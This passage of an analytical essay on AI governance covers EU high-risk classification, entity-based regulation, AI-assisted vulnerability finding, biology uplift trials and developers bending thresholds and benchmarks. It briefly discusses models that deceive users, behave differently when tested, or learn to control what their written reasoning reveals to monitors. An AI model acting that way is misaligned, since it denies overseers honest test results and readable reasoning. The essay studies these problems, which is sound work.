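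The draft guidelines are meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as useful for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially when they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets this as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It adds that many providers already advertise their general-purpose products for recruitment and legal research, and that they may find the presumption hard to rebut.

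An employer can still use the assistant to rank applicants even if the provider clearly excludes hiring in all its materials. Article 25 shifts the provider's obligations to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. If a firm with 30 employees pastes 200 CVs into the restricted chat assistant and asks for the best five candidates, the firm may have to carry out the risk assessment, testing and documentation that the developer would have had to complete for its own ranking tool.

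This is fair in that the employer chose the risky use, but the employer did not train the model and may know very little about how it works. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help with information, but not if that provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The exclusion that passes the duties to a small customer therefore also lets the developer withhold its technical documents. If the developer's website had shown recruiters using the assistant, the system would have been high-risk from the start under the draft guidelines, and the developer would have had the provider's duties. The European Commission is preparing separate guidance on when Article 25 applies.

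Classifying AI systems by their intended purpose does little to address the worst kinds of misuse. No developer would advertise a chat assistant for making nerve agents, even if the model could help make them. The EU AI Act treats such use as misuse, separate from the intended purpose. The EU covers this danger mainly through its rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it had to define by their capabilities and the computing power used to train them.

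### Regulating large developers as organisations

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue instead that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to the large companies that develop it, which avoids classifying either models or uses. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development for general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

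They argue in part that rules on use apply to too many people. They discuss HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies, other than small businesses, to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on someone's access to jobs or services. They argue that the bill, read literally, could have covered an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might even have covered an employer who asked a language model to help write the job description. The EU's exemption partly resolves this problem, since a tool that only turns a recruiter's list into a job description is not high-risk. But the provider still has to work out whether its tool is exempt.

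Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that users cannot deal with some of the most serious dangers. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a customer usually cannot detect this and may be deceived too. They do not want a law to apply only once a company finds dangerous abilities in its model, because companies would then have a reason not to look for them.

A law aimed at the company could cover risks that do not belong to any one model:

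- A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own powerful model.
- An employee might sabotage the company's security systems.
- A company might combine a capable model that knows little biology with a weaker one that knows how to make a pathogen.

Such a law could also require regular reports on dangerous abilities in anything the company was training, storing or using, so officials would not have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with bank regulation, since a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if it manages its risks badly. A drug, by contrast, usually stays the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately.

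The proposal is narrower than the EU's list of uses. It does not cover specialised software, such as programs that process insurance claims. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on use may still be necessary. A company that spends $20 million a year on a tool for ranking applicants would have no duties under their sample text, even if the tool discriminated against thousands of people. The two approaches therefore mostly address different dangers, and a government could adopt both.

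California and New York already combine thresholds for compute and annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a possible intermediate step in a law that covers companies based on their models but regulates the whole company. A later proposal, described by Lawfare in 2026, would require all frontier developers to follow the legally binding rules of a self-regulatory body. Companies could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Critics fear that the industry would control such a body, or that its rules would stifle development.

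Spending is also a proxy, and companies could try to get below the threshold. A developer might split a $1.2 billion budget among four subsidiaries that spend $300 million each. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one. They add that an obvious split would attract attention because there are so few firms at the frontier.

The high threshold spares start-ups, which cannot easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. But it works only as long as dangerous abilities are expensive to develop. Caputo (2025) warned that developers might be ceasing to depend on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, whose high cost regulators had relied on to identify the companies that mattered.

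Open models, whose parameters the developer publishes so that anyone can download and change them, make this problem worse. A start-up with a $50 million budget could take such a model, train it further on data about viruses and release the result without coming near the threshold. Even if the original developer were a large company with many duties, it could not monitor the copies or take them back.

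Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to the problem of dangerous models from smaller developers. If only a few smaller firms could build such models, a government could write a second set of rules for them. If the ability spread widely, it might consider strict limits on who could possess or use powerful models. They think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They have more confidence in protecting critical infrastructure against attack, partly by using the most advanced models for defence.

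## Whether harmful and protective abilities can be told apart

Ball and Ramakrishnan hope that defenders will use the most advanced models to protect critical infrastructure, but attackers can use the same models to break into it. People who want to regulate AI by its capabilities assume that tests can show whether a model is dangerous. Others reply that tests measure only what a model can do, and that the danger depends on who uses it against whom, as Fuller and later critics said of the tank. Cybersecurity is a good field in which to compare these views, because attackers and defenders already use AI there and several organisations count the results.

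### Finding flaws in software

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend, such as read private files. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find one. Defenders often also show that an attack would succeed before they repair the flaw with a patch, because a busy programmer may not act on a report without proof.

A test of how many flaws a model can find therefore measures both a protective ability and a harmful one, and the score is the same whether a defender or an attacker runs the model. On CyberGym, an academic test of this kind, language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

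Whether searching software for flaws makes its users safer depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly it is fixed. Users benefit if the developer finds it first and they install the patch in time. An attacker who finds it first has a zero-day, a flaw the developer does not know about. Announcing a flaw also alerts attackers, who may exploit it before users install the patch.

That race can be very short. An estimated 100,000 medical providers use OpenEMR, a free program for keeping patient records. In November 2026 researchers published more than 100 flaws in it. The security firm VulnCheck had set up decoy copies of the program, and Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. A clinic that took a week to update its software would have been exposed for about six days.

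### Many more flaws and somewhat more attacks

By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new flaws in the public catalogue that year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) also cites a lower count of 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to the use of AI to search for flaws.

Attackers have used only a small share of these flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) compared the number of flaws first known to be exploited in each half-year with the number published in the same period. The ratio fell from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026, and VulnCheck still put it at about 1.4 per cent in November. Garrity also examined 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 per cent), so these flaws did not seem more dangerous than others.

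A stable share can still mean more attacks, since 1.4 per cent of 50,000 flaws is 700 and 1.4 per cent of 100,000 is 1,400. The share itself is also doubtful, because more organisations can now add flaws to the catalogue, which makes the total grow even if software is no worse. The website Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share for this reason.

Counts of exploited flaws vary, but they have generally risen more slowly than the number of published flaws. Researchers at the technology company Cisco found that published flaws rose by 105 per cent in a year, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose by 37 per cent (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

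Google attributed the rise mainly to attackers exploiting serious flaws faster, rather than to many new zero-days (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). Garrity's figures also point to faster attacks, since the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. AI may therefore have helped attackers more with exploiting flaws soon after publication than with finding them before defenders do. It is too early to be sure, because attackers sometimes exploit a flaw months or years after its publication.

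### The repair queue

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and publishes a ledger of the results. Anthropic gave these totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
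| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Not all the reported flaws had been confirmed, because Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without outside review.

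VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in the ledger's individual entries, instead of using its headline total, and called this "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It also took the ledger's many duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. That seems to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate as a repeat of one of Anthropic's own findings.

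The ledger also leaves out much of the benefit. It does not include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. Companies with large security teams have probably gained more than volunteers have. Even so, Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

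AI speeds up the search for software flaws for both sides, but most of the later work falls on the defender, so two sides with equally good models can end up in unequal positions. An attacker needs one flaw that works, while the defender has to check each report, decide which flaws are urgent, write patches that do not break anything else, and get customers to install them. For example, maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor.

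VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the company had exaggerated the danger. But attackers would also have used few of the flaws if defenders had repaired the important ones in time, so we can't tell from this figure whether Anthropic exaggerated.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

The timing of a discovery mattered even more in cryptography. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures, which prove who a message or program came from. Its designers meant it to withstand future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

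Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, with occasional guidance from one researcher, found a better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. It cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remained impractical to break. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before publishing, and they withdrew the scheme the day after publication. The ability to break codes was purely protective in this case because the model found the weakness before anyone had deployed HAWK.

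In a harder case, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers. They had informed the US government and would move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of several years later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

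The companies argued that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". This is true if defenders replace the old cryptography before anyone else finds the same weaknesses, but the companies also noted in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, replacing the old cryptography will not protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

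Governments may also disagree about who the defenders are. The US National Security Agency both protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications. An American bank has good reason to want the agency to know early about a cryptographic weakness. A foreign ministry that still uses the affected cryptography might see the same disclosure as help for an attacker, even if everyone behaved as the companies intended.

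### Why more searching can help either side

Glaser and Kaufmann treated the offence-defence balance as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what a defender must spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, invaders can go round a wall that covers half of a border, but a wall along the whole border may stop them, so doubling both sides' spending could help the defender.

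They apply the same reasoning to software. Suppose a program contains *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each searching at random. On average, the number known only to the attacker is:

*A × (N − D) ÷ N*

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. The last column departs from their model by assuming that the defender repairs only one in five of the flaws it finds.

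| Flaws each side finds | Known only to the attacker | Known to the attacker and unrepaired, if the defender repairs one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 8.0 |

At first, more searching helps the attacker, because the two sides usually find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of all the flaws, the defender has already found most of those the attacker finds. Better tools could therefore make software less safe for some years and then much safer.

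The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which Garfinkel and Dafoe say favours the defender. But if programmers introduce flaws faster than defenders find them, defenders may never catch up. The Cisco researchers expect the surge in published flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would be consistent with defenders catching up.

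The model also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender knows about it. The last column shows how much depends on this assumption. If each side finds *x* flaws and the defender repairs a share *r* of its own, the attacker can still use *x − rx² ÷ N*. This number starts to fall only after *x* passes *N ÷ 2r*, which is less than *N* only if *r* is more than one half. A defender who repairs half or less of what it finds then never benefits when both sides search harder. The Glasswing figure of one in eight suggests that faster repairs may matter more than better searches, although it is a snapshot of a growing queue and the final share may be much higher.

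A law that listed flaw-finding as a dangerous ability might therefore be correct for neglected hospital software but wrong for a web browser with a large security team. Where it was correct, it might also become wrong within a few years, even if the ability itself stayed the same.

### Designing proteins and helping beginners

In January 2025 a team that included Susana Vázquez Torres and David Baker reported using AI to design proteins that protected mice from lethal snake toxins. Similar software could in principle help someone design something harmful. Later that year, Microsoft researchers reported that design software could produce variants of known toxins that some DNA suppliers' screening programs missed. They alerted the suppliers before publishing, and updated programs caught nearly all the variants most likely to work.

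That repair was quick because it was a software update. Even if AI designs a vaccine just as quickly, people still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients, which may leave an attacker months to do harm.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, discusses the argument over bioweapons and vaccines and is sceptical of predictions that new technology will sharply shift the balance between attackers and defenders. One piece of evidence is that death rates in conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. Nuclear weapons, for example, could kill hundreds of millions of people but have killed few since 1945, partly because governments fear retaliation.

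Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives another reason for doubt. In it, more investment helps defenders if they can eventually cover nearly every line of attack. A program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody knows whether vaccine makers could prepare for most pathogens an attacker might use. Cleaner indoor air and better masks may be more promising because they protect against many pathogens at once. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for later work.

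An attacker also needs practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks related to virus work. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the trial does not rule out a modest benefit.

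Beginners gained much more on written work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based problems as those with only the internet. Anthropic's 2025 trial, in which people drafted weapons plans, also found a large difference. The models available in mid-2025 seem to have helped people more with planning than with handling cells and equipment. A trained laboratory worker who lacks a plan might therefore gain more from a model than a beginner would. Newer models might help both more than these studies suggest.

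### Abilities with few peaceful uses

Some abilities may still favor harm or protection strongly enough to be classified. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its general purpose criterion with lists of chemicals. It places the tightest limits on those with little or no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and lighter controls on those that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene.

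Jervis's reasoning about tanks suggests sorting abilities by asking who would still want one if the other side gave it up. Programmers would want to find software flaws even if there were no criminals, because flaws also make programs crash. Doctors would want new proteins even if nobody made bioweapons. But hardly anyone would need detailed help with assembling a nerve agent, and the few exceptions, such as laboratories that test protective equipment, are easy to identify. Making a pathogen spread more easily is more disputed. Some scientists say such research helps them prepare for natural outbreaks, while others consider it too dangerous.

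Harmful and protective uses are easier to separate in requests than in whole models. A government can restrict sarin without restricting chlorine, because they are separate substances. A model that knows enough virology to help develop a vaccine may also know enough to answer a dangerous question. Its developer can block the dangerous answers, but the knowledge remains in the model, and a user may be able to divide a harmful project into questions that look innocent. Cybersecurity is harder still, because an attacker's request to find a flaw can look the same as a defender's.

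### Choosing users instead of models

AI companies have responded by giving some users more access than others. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls cybersecurity "inherently dual use" and describes three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify. These professionals can use its most capable models with fewer restrictions, while its generally available models block most cybersecurity work. OpenAI decided that its Astra model had reached "critical" cyber ability, the higher of its two capability thresholds. It planned a broad release but limited the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

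These programmes largely accept that danger depends on the user, much as licensing rules do when they let a quarry buy explosives that the public cannot. They could give defenders a head start. In the program with ten flaws, suppose each side can find two without the new model and eight with it. If both sides have the model, or neither does, the attacker knows of an average of 1.6 flaws that the defender does not. If only the defender has it, the average falls to 0.4.

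That head start may be short. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" for strengthening defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) described that window as a matter of months.

Restricting access also leaves out some defenders. A volunteer who maintains a program, or a clinic with one computer technician, may not qualify or have time to apply. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate programming. It offers free scans to open-source projects, but by October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. VulnCheck complains that the scans leave the checking to maintainers.

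Outsiders also find closed programmes hard to judge. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds details and effectively says "trust us". He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from attackers gives defenders little extra time.

Publication can make a claim much easier to check. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that anyone could run the code for the attack on HAWK and see that it worked. Publishing the methods behind the weaknesses announced in December would let researchers check them in the same way and look for similar problems elsewhere, but it could also help attackers before companies had replaced the old cryptography.

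Vetting cannot guarantee good behaviour either. An approved employee may misuse the model, or a criminal may steal the employee's password. The company also has to decide which organisations count as defenders, and a security firm that works for one government may be a threat to another. And vetting achieves little once someone else releases a comparable open model.

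## Whether the regulated can bend the measure

Most definitions of dangerous AI, like the vetting of users, rely on companies' own judgment. Developers count their own training compute, run most of the tests on their models, and write the safety frameworks that California and New York require them to follow. A company trying to escape a rule could design a product to fall just below a threshold, influence the test results, interpret its own framework in its favor, or lobby for a different measure. There is good evidence of some of these practices and very little of others.

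### Designing to stay under the line

Chips are the clearest case in AI. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both calculating speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the restricted A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test", which shows that it designed the chip to fit the rule. It also made a similar version of a faster chip, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

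A year later the government dropped the limit on data exchange and relied mainly on computing performance, calculated as a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The A800 scored 4,992 (312 × 16), just above the limit of 4,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored about 2,368 (148 × 16) but had very fast memory, which helps when running a finished model. Like the cruisers that navies built just under 10,000 tons, all these chips were legal when Nvidia designed them.

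No comparable evidence has come to light about training runs. Some developers now get good results with compute below the legal thresholds, but they have a commercial reason to do so. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, and a developer that keeps up with this trend saves money whether or not a law applies. DeepSeek also had limited access to the best chips, so the low training compute of its V3 model is not evidence of evasion.

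An internal message telling engineers to stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be evidence that a developer was deliberately staying below the 10²⁵ threshold. So would an unusual cluster of models, such as twelve trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP and only two with slightly more. But many developers do not publish their training compute, and outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model that an outsider places just below the threshold may be well above it, so even widespread evasion could go unnoticed.

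### Shaping test results

Companies have chosen which test results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular website, ranks models by showing users two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models there and published only the best scores. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed some of the paper's figures and said that any developer could submit models for private testing.

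This practice raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose all 27 versions have a true score of 1,300, but each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 measured scores will be about 1,320. Meta also submitted an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, that ranked near the top. The version people could download ranked much lower when the site tested it.

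Companies can also have innocent reasons for leaving out a test. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that they have stopped reporting results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on it in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model that has not been trained on the answers cannot score much above 93 per cent. The companies presumably dropped the test because it no longer showed any progress.

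In these cases, companies wanted high scores because high scores attract customers. On a test for dangerous abilities, a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards has a reason to want a low score. It could test a weaker version of its model, allow too little time, or report the lowest of several results. There is no well-documented case of a leading developer doing this deliberately. Results can also be misleading without any dishonesty by the company, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

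Some companies have instead applied safeguards before their tests required them. OpenAI treated its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, although it wrote in the model's safety report that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that threshold. The company then faced a dispute over what a High rating required.

### Interpreting one's own wording

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about a month after California's SB 53 took effect. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to stop models with High cyber ability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so might have broken the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes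 watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

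The Midas Project also doubted OpenAI's finding on autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led public tests of independent work. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts.

OpenAI therefore treated uncertainty about cyber capability and autonomy differently. It assumed that the model had reached the cyber threshold, despite having no definitive evidence of this. It also lacked a definitive measure of autonomy, but concluded that the model was below the level that mattered. That conclusion may have been correct, but it spared OpenAI from adding safeguards.

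The timing also helps the critics, because OpenAI published its clarification together with the model. SB 53 lets a company change its framework, and the critics' case would have been much weaker if OpenAI had changed the wording first. But a company that had drafted a sentence badly and noticed only when it mattered would also clarify it late. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so in February there was no official view of which reading was right.

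### Lobbying over the threshold

Lawmakers in California and New York kept the figure of 10²⁶ operations through two years of lobbying, but they changed the tests around it.

| Text | Compute test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, as introduced in February 2024 | 10²⁶, or enough for similar performance | None |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
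| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ | Training cost above $100 million |
| California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties |

The most important change was probably the removal of the performance test. The first draft of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. At the rate Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match that model two years later with 1/36 as many operations, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The first draft would have covered the newer model, but none of the later texts does.

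Start-ups and open-source developers had complained that they could not tell whether the draft applied to them. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the $100 million test largely to reassure them. The biggest developers gained little from the change because they expected to spend more than that.

Those developers mostly objected to other parts of SB 1047. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Anthropic asked for less enforcement before any harm had occurred, and after amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. SB 1047 would have required developers to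 be able to shut their models down, while SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information, so the duties seem to have mattered more than the threshold.

New York's switch from training cost to revenue had a clearer effect on who was covered. Suppose a start-up has raised $3 billion from investors, earns $50 million a year, and spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It would have counted as a large developer under the original RAISE Act but does not under the amended version. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

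The technology industry put pressure on New York's legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced a campaign against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors. But this opposition is not evidence that the industry preferred one threshold over another, and the public record does not clearly show who asked for the revenue test.

Better evidence comes from Europe. In June 2023 Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to EU officials the year before. OpenAI argued in it that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. The company was asking legislators to classify AI by its use, which would place most duties on other companies. The final AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, but other companies and several governments had argued for the same approach, so OpenAI's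 influence is hard to separate from theirs.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 two leading developers argued publicly over how to measure AI progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Language models predict one token at a time. A tester shows the model part of a text, notes the probability it gives to the token that comes next, and repeats this through the rest of the text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. The table shows two imaginary models predicting the same three tokens.

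| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the correct first token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Second token | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Third token | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Loss | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |

On average, Model A's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens, and Model B's to a choice between two. A lower score is better.

OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has used its own unpublished code as the test text and kept that code out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7). When the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but does not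 know what they will be.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for instance by developing a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that he did not say where the first limit should be.

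OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted "evolving limits" on how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before each step. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, called this a fancy way of saying there were no limits. That criticism is harsh, since a limit that moves only after developers meet a condition is still a limit. But the proposal had no initial figure or definite condition, so nobody could yet break the limit.

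There is a safety argument for the measure. OpenAI researchers including Pachocki reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with lower perplexity can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so a monitor that reads the written reasoning has less evidence to work with. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected further evidence for this link and asked all leading developers to publish their figures.

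### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining.
- A developer can change the score by changing how it trains or tests the model.
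- A cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

The figures support the first objection. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the loss for several OpenAI models beside their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
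| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable on this index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Pachocki had anticipated part of this. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he names four difficulties in his essay: perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to particular dangers, they miss progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. He also wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, so Kaplan's objection applies most strongly to a limit on perplexity alone.

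Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress such a limit would miss. He compared 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models. About 52 per cent of the progress would therefore have continued under the limit. The plausible range is 35 to 75 per cent, and the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

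The real effect of a cap could be smaller, because companies would have a reason to move money and researchers from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They were already doing so before anyone proposed a cap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers made little further progress in scaling up pretraining and turned to reinforcement learning, which produced models such as o1 and o3. A further shift would therefore not prove that a company was evading the cap.

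The monitoring study also gives some support to Kaplan's warning about danger. It found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. More reinforcement learning can therefore make the written reasoning less trustworthy, while better pretraining lets a model leave more of its reasoning unwritten. If a rule limited only one of these, models could still become harder to monitor through the other.

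### How a developer could change its score

Perplexity scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although its prediction of the word is no better. Testers can correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

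The correction matters because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) noted on the day of the proposal that an uncorrected limit would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Within hours, several OpenAI employees replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy, which gave up any advantage OpenAI might have intended.

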